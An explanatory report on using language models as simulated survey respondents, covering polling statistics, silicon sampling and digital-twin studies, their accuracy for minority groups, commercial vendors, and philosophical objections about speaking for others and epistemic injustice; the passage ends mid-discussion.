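# Simulated survey respondents: how AI stand-ins misrepresent minority groups, and the rules for using them

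## How language models are made to answer as people and populations

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer survey questions as a described person would. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a description of a person and a question, it continues with an answer. Researchers, companies, campaigns and public bodies now collect these answers, called synthetic responses, in large numbers, and some treat the totals as poll results. The practice is fast and cheap, but the answers can misdescribe minority groups, and people can present them as real public opinion. Readers can better judge these dangers if they know how an ordinary poll works, how populations were simulated before language models, and how a written persona leads to a published percentage.

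### An ordinary poll

Pollsters question some people to learn about everyone. In a good poll, they invite people at random, and those who answer make up the sample. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a typical case. In February 2026, this US polling organisation invited 5,854 adults from a panel it had recruited at random, and 5,119 answered, a response rate of 87%. The rate falls to 3% when the count includes everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or had dropped out of it.

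The people who answer a poll never quite match the population, so pollsters weight their answers. If a group makes up 12% of adults but only 8% of the sample, each respondent from that group counts one and a half times. The weighted result for the whole population is called the topline. A result for one part of the population, such as Black adults, is called a subgroup estimate.

The margin of error measures how far a survey result is likely to be off by chance. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people giving a certain answer. If the pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within that distance of the truth. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of a poll of 1,067 people, which has a margin of 3 points either way. Such a poll would include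 about 160 Hispanic respondents, and the margin for them alone is 8 points, or 16 points for the gap between two candidates.

Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many interviews. Weighting widens the margin. Figures from Pew Research Center's *Sample sizes and margins of error, 2025 National Public Opinion Reference Survey* (2025) show both effects. The last column below gives the formula's result with p at 50%, and most of the difference from the published margin comes from weighting and the sample design.

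| Group | Interviews | Published margin (points) | Formula alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5,022 | ±1.9 | ±1.4 |
| White adults | 3,304 | ±2.3 | ±1.7 |
| Hispanic adults | 757 | ±5.0 | ±3.6 |
| Black adults | 512 | ±6.0 | ±4.3 |
| Asian adults (English speakers only) | 211 | ±8.9 | ±6.7 |

If 52% of the Black respondents in a survey with more than 5,000 interviews support a policy, the true figure could easily be 46% or 58%. Many groups are even smaller, and Pew Research Center publishes no estimate for a group with fewer than 100 interviews, or with an effective sample (the number of interviews after allowing for the precision lost to weighting) below 50. An ordinary national poll therefore often has no publishable result for a small religious or ethnic minority, and simulated respondents look most attractive for these groups.

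### Simulated populations before language models

Planners and epidemiologists were simulating populations long before language models were used as survey respondents. In this older sense, a synthetic population is a collection of simulated people who, as a group, match the statistics of a real population. *A synthetic population for agent-based modelling in Canada* (Prédhumeau and Manley, 2023) describes one in which each simulated person has an age, sex, income, education, employment and location. Each has traits that a real person could have, but none corresponds to an actual Canadian.

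Two kinds of model use such data. A microsimulation applies rules, such as a proposed tax schedule, to every simulated person and adds up the effects. Statistics Canada maintains a synthetic population for analysing taxes and transfers. In an agent-based model, the simulated people also act and affect one another. The epidemic model in *FRED (A Framework for Reconstructing Epidemic Dynamics)* has an agent for every resident of a region, and infections can pass through the agents' households, schools and workplaces. Prédhumeau and Manley made their synthetic population partly to forecast how older people in Winnipeg would use on-demand driverless vehicles.

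Census offices publish totals for each small area, such as the number of people over 65 or with a degree, and an anonymised file of complete records for a small fraction of the population. Statisticians call the totals margins. For the 2016 Canadian census, the file covers 2.7% of people. The most common way to combine the two sources is iterative proportional fitting. The modeller starts with the complete records and adjusts their weights until the age totals match those of the area. The modeller then does the same for sex, which slightly changes the age totals, and repeats both steps until all the totals match at once. *Impact of demographic disparities in social distancing and vaccination on influenza epidemics* used this technique to simulate Miami-Dade County in Florida and a rural county in Virginia.

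Matching the totals for each trait doesn't determine how the traits combine. In an invented district of 1,000 people, suppose 100 are Muslim and 300 are over 65. Those totals would fit if all 100 Muslims were over 65, or if none were. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as traits are added. In *A Generative Framework for the Creation of Multi-Attribute Geographically-Explicit Synthetic Population*, Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) use five traits, which give 3,000 possible combinations. They point out that older methods often ignore or underrepresent the rare ones.

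The file of complete records should show which traits go together, but it is small. Surveys for this purpose typically reach 1% to 5% of the population (Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq, 2026, *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes*), so some combinations that exist in the population will be missing from the file by chance. Modellers call these sampling zeros. Proportional fitting cannot repair them, because it works by multiplication and zero times any weight is zero. A group wholly absent from the sample therefore cannot appear in the simulation that uses it (Garrido, Borysov and colleagues, 2019, *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis*).

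Newer methods train a neural network on the records so that it can generate combinations that do not appear in them. The network may also generate impossible combinations, called structural zeros, such as small children with driving licences. Abbasi and colleagues, working with a Montreal travel survey, changed how such a network was trained and raised its recovery of valid combinations missing from the training data by 6.6 to 10 percentage points, while impossible ones became rarer. They could check this because they had kept part of a real survey out of the training data. Anyone who simulates opinions needs a similar check, but there is no census of opinions to provide it.

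### A silicon sample, step by step

A census-based synthetic population has only the traits that its sources recorded, so it can't answer new questions. A language model can produce an answer to any question, which lets researchers create a silicon sample, a set of synthetic responses generated from many personas and treated as if it were a survey sample.

Researchers first choose profiles, which are combinations of traits such as age, sex, race, region and party. The profiles have to come from outside the model, because its training text overrepresents some kinds of people and asking it for "a typical American" would reproduce that slant. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the term "silicon sampling", therefore copied the profiles of real participants in large US surveys. Researchers can also take profiles from census tables.

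Next the researcher turns each profile into a persona prompt, the text that tells the model whom to answer as. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, used three styles found in earlier work: an imitation interview, a description in the first person ("My sex is...") and one in the second person. An invented prompt of the second-person kind might read:

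> It is 2026. You live in Ohio. You are a Black woman between 40 and 49 years old. You finished high school and you work full time. You think of yourself as a political independent. Answer the following survey question from this person's point of view. Should your city spend more, less or about the same on public transport? Reply only with 1 for more, 2 for less or 3 for about the same.

Those few lines are all the information the model has about this woman. The model isn't told whether she owns a car, what the buses are like where she lives or whether her sister drives a bus. It fills the gaps with whatever its training has associated with the words "Black", "woman", "Ohio" and the rest.

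Small decisions about how to ask the questions matter more than one would expect. Models tend to choose some answer labels more often than others, so Kumagae and Kaneko shuffled the options wherever these had no natural order. They also varied the wording of the instruction and the order of the traits. Most earlier studies put each question in a fresh prompt, so two synthetic respondents with the same profile were interchangeable, and nothing connected a respondent's answers on abortion with its answers on taxes. Kumagae and Kaneko instead included up to three of the respondent's earlier answers in each prompt. With 100 questions, 100 synthetic respondents per profile and 1,333 profiles, the study required 13.33 million queries per model.

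Last, the researcher collects the replies, sets aside refusals and unreadable ones, and tallies the rest like survey answers. To get the topline figure for an answer, the researcher multiplies each profile's share of the population by the share of its synthetic respondents who gave that answer, then adds the products. Correct census shares ensure the right mix of profiles, but how people with a given profile answer comes entirely from the model. This limitation recurs throughout the dispute over silicon samples.

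The margin of error loses its usual meaning with simulated respondents. A researcher can generate 10,000 answers from Black personas in an afternoon, and the polling formula will then give a margin of about 1 point. That margin describes how much the model's answers would vary if the researcher ran it again, not how far they are from the answers Black Americans would give. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, avoids the phrase "synthetic sample" because no sampling takes place.

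Researchers can also combine the old and new methods. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) took language models' answers to health questions, used them to build census-matched synthetic populations of Colorado and Mississippi, and compared the results with populations built on a real federal health survey. For general health in Mississippi, the models reproduced the geographic pattern slightly better than the real survey did (a correlation of 0.874 for Google's Gemini and 0.857 for OpenAI's GPT, against 0.832 for the survey). But the simulated people tended to be too healthy, and the models did badly on insurance coverage in both states. A simulation can evidently reproduce differences between places while getting the overall level wrong, and its accuracy on one question is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

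### Digital twins

A digital twin is a synthetic respondent modelled on a specific real person rather than an invented one. It is built from that person's recorded answers, interviews or behaviour, and is meant to answer new questions as they would.

Researchers build twins from different kinds of data. Joon Sung Park's team used transcripts of two-hour interviews. Olivier Toubia's team asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions each over four rounds of surveys. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, used a long-running German household survey, which was not designed for building twins and is closer to the data companies already have. They followed the usual steps. For each of 500 people, they had answers to up to 949 questions. They set 183 of these questions aside and put some or all of the rest into the prompt, either as raw questions and answers or as a condensed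 written portrait. Then they asked the model the 183 hidden questions and compared its replies with the person's real answers.

The comparison gives partial credit. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.833.

Twins have a practical advantage over personas because researchers can combine them into any group they later want to study, whereas nobody can break a persona for "Hispanic men under 30" down into individual men. But each twin requires a real person who has already answered many questions. A minority with few respondents in the original survey will also have few twins, which is the sampling-zero problem again. Researchers can fill that gap with personas, though the weaknesses of the persona method then return for the group that was missing.

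### Three uses

What a wrong answer costs depends on what people do with it, and Rothschild and colleagues separate three uses.

Some researchers run synthetic respondents through a questionnaire before any human sees it, to find broken routing (such as a childless respondent being sent to the questions about schools), ambiguous wording or a survey that takes too long. They then discard the responses. If the model misrepresents Black voters, the pretest may miss a question that Black voters would find odd, but no false figure about them reaches the public.

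Other researchers use language models to fill in answers missing from a survey of real people, either because respondents skipped a question or because too few members of some group took part. Statisticians have filled such gaps for decades with methods called imputation. A related method, multilevel regression with poststratification, estimates opinion in small groups by drawing on similar people elsewhere in the data and then weighting by census counts. Both approaches use models with explicit assumptions that a critic can inspect and change. How a language model gets from prompt to answer can't be inspected in the same way. It may draw on patterns unrelated to the survey, and the fewer real answers a group has, the less data there is to constrain the model's answers.

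The third use is to replace respondents altogether. Some vendors now sell "samples" that contain no human answers. Simile, which sells synthetic panels, raised $100 million in February 2026, as Kinzinger and Hartmann note. In this use, the synthetic responses are the study's findings, and nothing else in the study can reveal whether they are wrong about a group.

### Four ways to get a group wrong

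A simulation can be accurate for a minority group in at least four ways, and it can succeed in some while failing in others.

The most obvious failure is a wrong average, such as when half of a group supports a policy but the simulation estimates 30%. One cause is misportrayal, in which the simulated answers resemble what outsiders say about a group more than what its members say. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), misportrayal affects marginalised groups most.

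A simulation may also show too little variety within the group, which is called flattening. Suppose that members of a group, asked to rate the police from 1 to 7, give every answer on the scale, with an average of 4. A simulation in which every member answers 4 gets the average right but loses the disagreement. Researchers can detect this by dividing the spread (the standard deviation) of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. A ratio well below 1 means flattening. Flattening may not show up in accuracy scores. When Kinzinger and Hartmann removed all personal information from one model's prompts, its answers no longer differed from person to person, but its accuracy score was still about 0.65 out of 1, because many people give the most common answer to many questions.

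Simulations can also misstate the gap between groups. If 50% of a minority and 60% of the majority support a measure, and a simulation returns 45% and 65%, each figure is off by 5 points, which is less than the margin of error for Black adults in the Pew survey above. But the gap between the groups has doubled, from 10 points to 20. Errors in the other direction can hide a real disagreement. Anyone who wants to know whether a policy divides a city along racial lines will care more about this gap than about either percentage.

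The hardest failure to see is when a simulation gets the share of people holding each opinion right but misrepresents which opinions they hold together. If half of a group wants more police officers and half wants shorter prison sentences, 40% of the group might in reality hold both views. A simulation could match both halves but have only 10% holding both. It would then show two opposing camps, when many people in the group want both more policing and less punishment. The same problem arose with census traits in the example of the elderly Muslims.

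Kumagae and Kaneko designed a test for this kind of error. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a single point, so that people who answer alike lie close together. They measured the distance from every real respondent to the nearest simulated one, took the 95th percentile of these distances, and divided it by the same measure among the real respondents. A score of 1 means that the simulation resembles the real people as closely as a second human sample would. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one large US survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on another. Drawing each answer at random from the real totals for that question, without regard to who gave which answers, came closer to 1, with scores of 1.16 and 1.25. A simple statistical model that also kept the links between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09.

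The comparison favors the two statistical methods, which had access to the real answers when the language models did not. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore also corrected the language models' answers so that the totals for each question matched the human totals. This improved the scores, to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the first survey, but they still fell short of the simple statistical model. Most of the six language models were small or inexpensive. Larger ones from OpenAI and Google mostly came closer to the real respondents, but they also did worse than the simple statistical model.

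Some models produced only typical people, so unusual respondents had no simulated counterpart. Others, on the second survey, produced combinations of answers far from those of any real respondent. A buyer who checks a silicon sample against published poll results one question at a time would notice neither problem.

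## The case for simulated respondents

Proponents of silicon samples argue that a simulation only has to improve on what a researcher or a government would otherwise have. Surveys of real people are slow, expensive and sometimes badly wrong, and nobody surveys some groups at all.

### The trouble with human surveys

In *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, Gligorić puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000. The most reliable surveys take extra work. Courtney Kennedy, who heads Pew Research Center's work on methods, explains in its *Q&A* on threats to polling that Pew draws home addresses at random, writes to them by post and lets people answer by phone if they dislike the web. Response rates have fallen over the decades, and even with this work Pew's cumulative rate is the 3% mentioned earlier.

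Many pollsters have therefore turned to opt-in panels, where anyone can sign up online to answer surveys for small rewards. These panels supply large numbers of minority respondents cheaply, but their estimates for minority groups are among their least accurate. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a study from the summer of 2021, in which 29,937 adults from three randomly recruited panels and three opt-in providers answered the same questionnaire. Pew's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compares each group's answers with official statistics on 25 topics, such as food stamps, citizenship and military service. The opt-in estimates were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points for White adults, 7.2 for Black adults, 10.8 for Hispanic adults and 11.2 for adults under 30. The random panels were off by 3.6 to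 3.8 points for Black, Hispanic and young adults.

Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who don't answer honestly. Official figures show that 0.1% of adults received three or four of the government benefits on the questionnaire in a single year. In the opt-in samples, 6% to 9% of all adults claimed this, as did 16% to 19% of those who said they were Hispanic. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 24% of respondents who claimed to be Hispanic also said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Bogus respondents, as pollsters call them, click through surveys for the reward and often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because pollsters are looking for such people.

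This can do damage. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts how a December 2023 poll by The Economist and YouGov made international news when it found that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group.

Proponents of simulation can argue that if some of the Hispanic respondents in a cheap poll are other people pretending to be Hispanic, the buyer is already paying for impersonations, and a language model might imitate Hispanic respondents more accurately.

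But that compares simulation with the weakest kind of human survey, and pollsters can partly fix the problems with those surveys. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polks*, put trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Before screening, 13% of the respondents who said they were Hispanic answered yes to at least ten of a set of 15 yes/no questions, which hardly anyone answering truthfully would do. After Mercer removed everyone who had fallen for a trap, the share answering yes that often was no higher than 2% in any group. No screening method caught every bogus respondent, though, and opt-in panels now also face AI programs that fill in surveys for money.

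### What simulation might add

Once a simulation is running, each further question costs very little, so researchers can ask far more than a human panel would tolerate. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) suggests using simulations to test public health messages, product launches and responses to economic or political shocks. A health department could test 200 versions of a vaccination leaflet on simulated parents, discard those that seem to put them off, and show the best three to real parents. It could also look for objections to a benefit cut before anyone loses money. The brief adds that the technology is not yet reliable enough for such uses.

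Simulation might also help pollsters reach people they miss. Gligorić proposes testing different invitations on simulated members of groups that rarely respond, estimating how much payment would persuade people in those groups to take part, and predicting where a sample will have too few respondents. Most of the objections to silicon samples don't apply to this use, because the model helps recruit members of a minority instead of answering for them.

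Simulated respondents could also spare real ones some distress. Questions about rape, torture or the death of a child can distress the people best placed to answer them, and researchers usually need several attempts to get such questions right. If they tested early drafts on simulated respondents, fewer survivors would have to answer badly worded questions. The argument is much weaker if the simulation replaces survivors entirely, because the model may be wrong about what distresses them.

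### Algorithmic fidelity

All of these uses depend on the model answering somewhat as the real group would. Argyle and colleagues introduced the term algorithmic fidelity for how closely a model's answers reproduce the patterns of opinion in real human groups. Researchers had often complained that language models absorb the prejudices in their training text. Argyle and colleagues argued that these prejudices make simulation possible, because a model has many biases, each typical of some part of society, and a good persona prompt can call up the right one.

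Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for simulated answers. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. Readers should also be able to infer from the answers what kind of person the prompt described. The answers should follow naturally from the prompt. Finally, the relationships among traits, opinions and behaviour should match those in human data. They set no pass mark and asked for repeated support across surveys, measures and groups.

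They tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. First they had it list four words describing Democrats or Republicans, as participants in an earlier survey had done. They then showed the human and simulated lists to 2,873 people, who thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the simulated ones. These judges guessed the writer's party correctly more often for human lists (60.1%) than for simulated lists (52.8%), though both figures were well above the 33% expected by chance.

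In the second test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the traits of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had it complete a sentence about how each had voted for president. The simulated Republican share of the vote was 1.3 points too low in 2012, 4.5 points too low in 2016 and 6 points too high in 2020. The 2020 election took place after the model's training text ended. The table gives the share of individual votes that GPT-3 predicted correctly.

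| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| White | 82% | 85% | 89% |
| Black | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| Hispanic | 86% | 90% | 83% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The model's top score for Black voters is misleading, because Black Americans vote so overwhelmingly for Democrats that a program that answered "Democrat" for every Black persona would also score very well. Argyle and colleagues also report a correlation that one-sided voting inflates less, and on that measure the model did worse for Black than for White respondents in all three elections (0.71 against 0.87 in 2012). The prompts also included each person's party and ideology, which are nearly enough to predict the vote. For pure independents, whose party doesn't indicate how they will vote, the model did little better than chance in 2020.

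The third test, which went beyond voting, gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's survey answers from 2016 and had it supply the twelfth. Argyle and colleagues then measured how strongly each pair of answers was related, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found an average difference of only −0.026 between the simulated and human data. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average, so it shows that the model had no general tendency to exaggerate or understate these relationships, but it is much weaker evidence that the model got any particular one right.

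This was impressive for a first attempt with a model that is now very old, and the word lists cost only $29 to generate. Argyle and colleagues recommended using silicon samples to test question wording and choose what to study, either before researchers collected human data or where they had none.

### Interviews with 1,000 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, replaced the short list of traits with a life story. They had 1,052 Americans each talk for two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To question a person's digital twin, which the team called a generative agent, they put that person's whole transcript into the prompt and told the model to imitate them.

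The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard US survey of attitudes. Two weeks later they answered them again, because people don't always give the same answer twice and it would be unfair to expect a twin to be more consistent than its original. The headline result takes account of this:

normalised accuracy = (twin's agreement with the person) ÷ (person's agreement with their own earlier answers) = 68.85% ÷ 81.25% ≈ 0.85

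The twins therefore gave the wrong answer about 31% of the time, compared with 73% for random guessing. People often quote the result without mentioning the division. For example, Synthetic Users, a vendor, says on its website that the simulations achieved "85% accuracy".

Agents that received only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 0.71. Agents based on interviews scored 14 points higher, at 0.85, and kept most of that gain when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript (0.79). In economic games played for real money, however, the interviews did not significantly change the size of the errors.

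Park and colleagues also measured the gap in accuracy between the group whose answers the agents predicted best and the group they predicted worst. On the General Social Survey, the gap by ideology was 12.35 percentage points for agents given basic traits and 7.85 for agents given interviews. The gap by race fell from 3.33 points to 2.08. Proponents can fairly cite these results as evidence that richer data makes simulations more equally accurate across groups. But only 154 participants described themselves as Black and 53 as Asian, so the racial gap is a rough estimate. It is also based on how often the agents predicted individuals correctly, and such scores can miss flattening.

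The experimental results are the most relevant to testing policies in advance. The participants and their twins took part in five psychology experiments, and the same four produced an effect in both groups. The effect sizes had a correlation of 0.98, but much of that comes from one very large effect, and the correlation across the other four is about 0.75. Effects were also exaggerated among the twins. In an experiment on power and trust, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations among people and 2.97 among twins. Someone using such twins to test a policy might correctly predict the direction of people's reaction but be quite wrong about its strength.

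Park and colleagues have since revised the study with a much newer model and retitled it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The revision gives more detail about who was underrepresented: only 2.3% of participants had no high school degree, against a target of 10.6%. The revision also warns that anyone who needs accurate results for subgroups must first check that the simulation reproduces them, and that the findings don't establish that simulated answers can or should replace human ones.

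### Toothpaste and test-retest reliability

Companies want to know which of their product ideas people will like, a simpler need than political scientists have. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. The researchers worked for Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs, a consultancy.

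When they asked a model for a number directly, it nearly always answered 3, whereas most real people answered 4 or 5. So they let it reply in its own words, such as "I'd probably buy it", and converted the words into a rating afterwards. A second program turns each sentence into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, which makes it possible to calculate how similar two sentences are. Maier and colleagues compared each reply with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and made the probability of a rating proportional to

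(similarity to that rating's statement) − (similarity to the least similar statement)

A reply could therefore count partly as a 4 and partly as a 5. The simulated ratings now had a realistic spread, and the method needed no training on human answers. A conventional statistical model trained on half of the surveys ranked the products in the other half less accurately.

The study's well-known figure, 90% of human test-retest reliability, describes how well the simulation ranked the 57 products. Maier and colleagues randomly split the human respondents to each survey into two halves and correlated the halves' average product ratings, repeating this 2,000 times. They then divided the correlation between humans and simulation by the correlation between the two human halves, and got about 0.9.

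They treat the human correlation as a ceiling, but a simulation could exceed it. Each half-sample contains random error, so error from both halves lowers the correlation between them, while only one half's error would lower its correlation with a perfect prediction. Suppose the two halves have a correlation of 0.64. A perfect prediction would then have a correlation of 0.8 with either half, and a score of 125% (0.8 divided by 0.64). So a score of 90% is further from the best possible result than it sounds.

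The score also doesn't measure whether the simulation predicts individuals' answers, or whether simulated customers resemble real ones within any group. Maier and colleagues found that the models reproduced differences by age and income fairly well, but did not reliably reproduce differences by gender, region or ethnicity. Only nine of the 57 surveys had recorded ethnicity. The researchers had also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these surveys, so they could not say how well the statements would work on others.

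In a side experiment, they removed all demographic information from the prompts. The spread of ratings became even more lifelike, but the ranking score fell from 92% to 50%, and the simulated customers could hardly tell a good product from a bad one. A buyer who checked only whether the results looked like a normal survey would have preferred this worse simulation.

Maier and colleagues suggest using the method to screen many ideas and then testing the best ones on people. For this, a company mostly needs a good ranking, and a mistake affects only a product such as a toothpaste. A government that wants to know what share of Black parents support a school closure also needs the percentage to be accurate, and this study provides little evidence on whether it would be.

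### Firms and customers

Investors have found the case persuasive. Simile, a start-up that Joon Sung Park co-founded and runs, announced $200 million in new funding in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after its first $100 million. Its competitors include the start-up Aaru and the established survey companies Qualtrics and Toluna.

Simile says it can test products and brands faster and more cheaply than traditional market research, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). Its customers include the consultancy Deloitte and the financial app Wealthfront. In autumn 2025, CVS Health, an American pharmacy company, used 400,000 twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine (The Next Web, 2026). Daily Research News Online's *Funds and Two Billion Valuation for Simile* (2026) quotes Simile's mission as simulating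 "all eight billion people on earth, accurately and honestly".

In *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Park argues that a specialised company is necessary because leading AI models keep getting better at problems with right answers but not at behaving like actual people. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The academic results also don't automatically apply to Simile's product. The participants' consent doesn't allow Simile to use the Stanford interviews commercially, so the 85% figure describes different twins from the ones it sells.

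### When the alternative is no data

Even a quite inaccurate simulation of a minority could be better than what officials would otherwise rely on, and this is a stronger argument for proponents than any accuracy score. A ministry might want to know, for example, what a religious minority of 40,000 people thinks of a school reform. National polls include only a handful of its members and report no separate results for them. The ministry will decide anyway, and officials will probably assume that the minority thinks as everyone else does, or ask the two community leaders they happen to know.

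*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) comes close to testing this argument. On existing opinion surveys, its system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, against 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. The study also measured error on questions the system had not seen, as the share of answers that would have to change to match the real ones. The system's error was about 4.5 points, compared with about 5.6 points when the national result was used for every group, as the officials in the example might do. But the unseen questions came from the same families of surveys as the training data, so people had already collected human answers on related matters. The ministry in the example would have no such answers.

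Critics reply that a model is likely to be least accurate where data is scarcest. Maier and colleagues think their method worked because many people discuss toothpaste online, and they don't expect the method to work on subjects that people rarely write about. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found that models preserved group differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes, most of all between religious and ethnic groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.4, to simulate a national population that researchers had seldom studied, and the model's answers still differed meaningfully from those of real people.

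There is also often "no data" because nobody has paid to collect it. Pew describes random samples of small groups as particularly costly, not impossible, and the ministry could commission one if it cared enough about the answer. Cheap simulated figures might make the ministry less likely to do so.

Argyle and colleagues endorsed using silicon samples where human data is absent, but only after researchers had established that the model was faithful on that subject. If no survey has reached a group, there are no human answers to check the model against. The simulation might be much better than the officials' guess or somewhat worse, and the ministry could not tell which.

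## The case against letting a model speak for minority groups

Critics object that silicon samples misrepresent minority groups, and also that nobody should generate answers for these groups at all. A better model could resolve the first objection but not the second. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. Its practical obstacles include invented facts and attitudes that stay fixed at the date of training while public opinion changes. It calls other objections intrinsic because no improvement in the model would remove them.

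Imagining a simulator that is never wrong about a group helps separate objections to its errors from objections that would remain without them. Some objections are weaker against such a simulator than their authors suggest.

### Speaking for others

Most of this debate goes back to *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), in which the philosopher Linda Alcoff asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She gave two reasons for doubt. The first is that a speaker's social position affects what the words mean and how far listeners should believe them. For example, "Older passengers don't mind a longer walk to the stop" is better evidence coming from an 80-year-old than from a manager who wants to close the stop. The second is that when privileged people have spoken on behalf of less privileged people, they have often made the oppression worse.

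Alcoff still saw reasons for outsiders to speak for others. *Privilege and Speaking for Others* (2014), MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on her essay, lists them: some people are in no position to speak for themselves, silence gives up the chance of political change, and a person may stay silent merely to avoid criticism. People also can't limit themselves to speaking for their own group, because groups have no clear boundaries. She asked speakers to examine why they want to speak, consider how their own position bears on what they say, accept responsibility for it and think about its likely effects.

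A language model can't do any of this, but the person who publishes its answers can. If a consultant reports that 54% of Muslim women support a policy, and no Muslim women took part, the consultant is speaking for them and owes the account that Alcoff asked for.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) connects the worry to past disability research, in which sighted people in blindfolds have stood in for blind people. Someone who has just put on a blindfold lacks the skills that blind people acquire over years, such as using a cane or listening for traffic, so an experimenter who watches that person stumble learns about sudden loss of sight and very little about blindness. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) notes that such exercises can even lower people's opinion of what disabled people can do.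 The parallel with language models is fairly close, because sighted writers produce much of the text about blind people, and Wang and colleagues found in their experiment that simulated people with impaired vision resembled outsiders' imitations more than they did real people with impaired vision.

Their other example is autism. Parents and carers, most of whom presumably meant well, have often spoken for autistic people and argued for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves wanted accommodation and less stigma.

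The blindfold objection is only about inaccuracy, so a perfect simulator would overcome it. The autism case is harder to answer because the relatives misreported what autistic people wanted and also took their place in the discussion. Even if the relatives had reported every preference correctly, officials would still have been negotiating with parents, and autistic people would have had no chance to bargain, object to a compromise or change their minds after hearing the other side.

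When a silicon sample replaces respondents altogether, no member of the group has answered the question. The best reply is that pollsters also speak for people they never interviewed. They use a national poll with 500 Black respondents to estimate what tens of millions of Black Americans think, nearly all of whom they never contacted. With multilevel regression, described earlier, they even estimate opinion in places where hardly anyone answered. This defeats the view that people may only ever speak for themselves, which Alcoff also rejected. But those 500 respondents did answer for themselves, and random selection gave the other members of the group a chance of being among them. Multilevel regression also starts from answers that members of the public gave to the question.

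Defenders can also point out that human representatives often represent their groups poorly. *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap* (Berkowitz, 2020) discusses the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's unease at being asked, in elite settings, to speak for poor Black people whose lives are very different from his. A city that consults the one disabled professor on its mailing list has a similar problem. Townsend and Lupin describe people whom outsiders treat as spokespersons although neither those people nor their groups accept the role. Still, Táíwò could publicly object to the role others had given him, whereas a silicon sample will produce answers for any group it is assigned.

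A poll of blind passengers is meant to collect the views of people with an interest in the result, so impartiality is the wrong quality in a respondent, even if it is useful in a judge. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) raises the possibility that a model might judge more impartially than people because it has no social position. It has no race or income, pays no tax and does not use buses. Neuman adds that a model also has no direct experience of hunger, humiliation or discrimination.

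### Epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term epistemic injustice for wrongs done to people as knowers. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) analyses one kind, in which listeners give a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice, as when police officers disbelieve a witness because he is Black. In another kind, which she calls hermeneutical, people cannot make sense of their own experience, or explain it to others, because society has no concept for it. *Anticipatory Epistemic Injustice* (Lee, 2021) gives the standard example of women who had to describe what was happening to them at work before the phrase "sexual harassment" existed.

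Silicon samples come closest to what Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice. This kind "takes place in silence", in her phrase, because people whose word counts for little tend not to be asked at all, rather than being heard and disbelieved.

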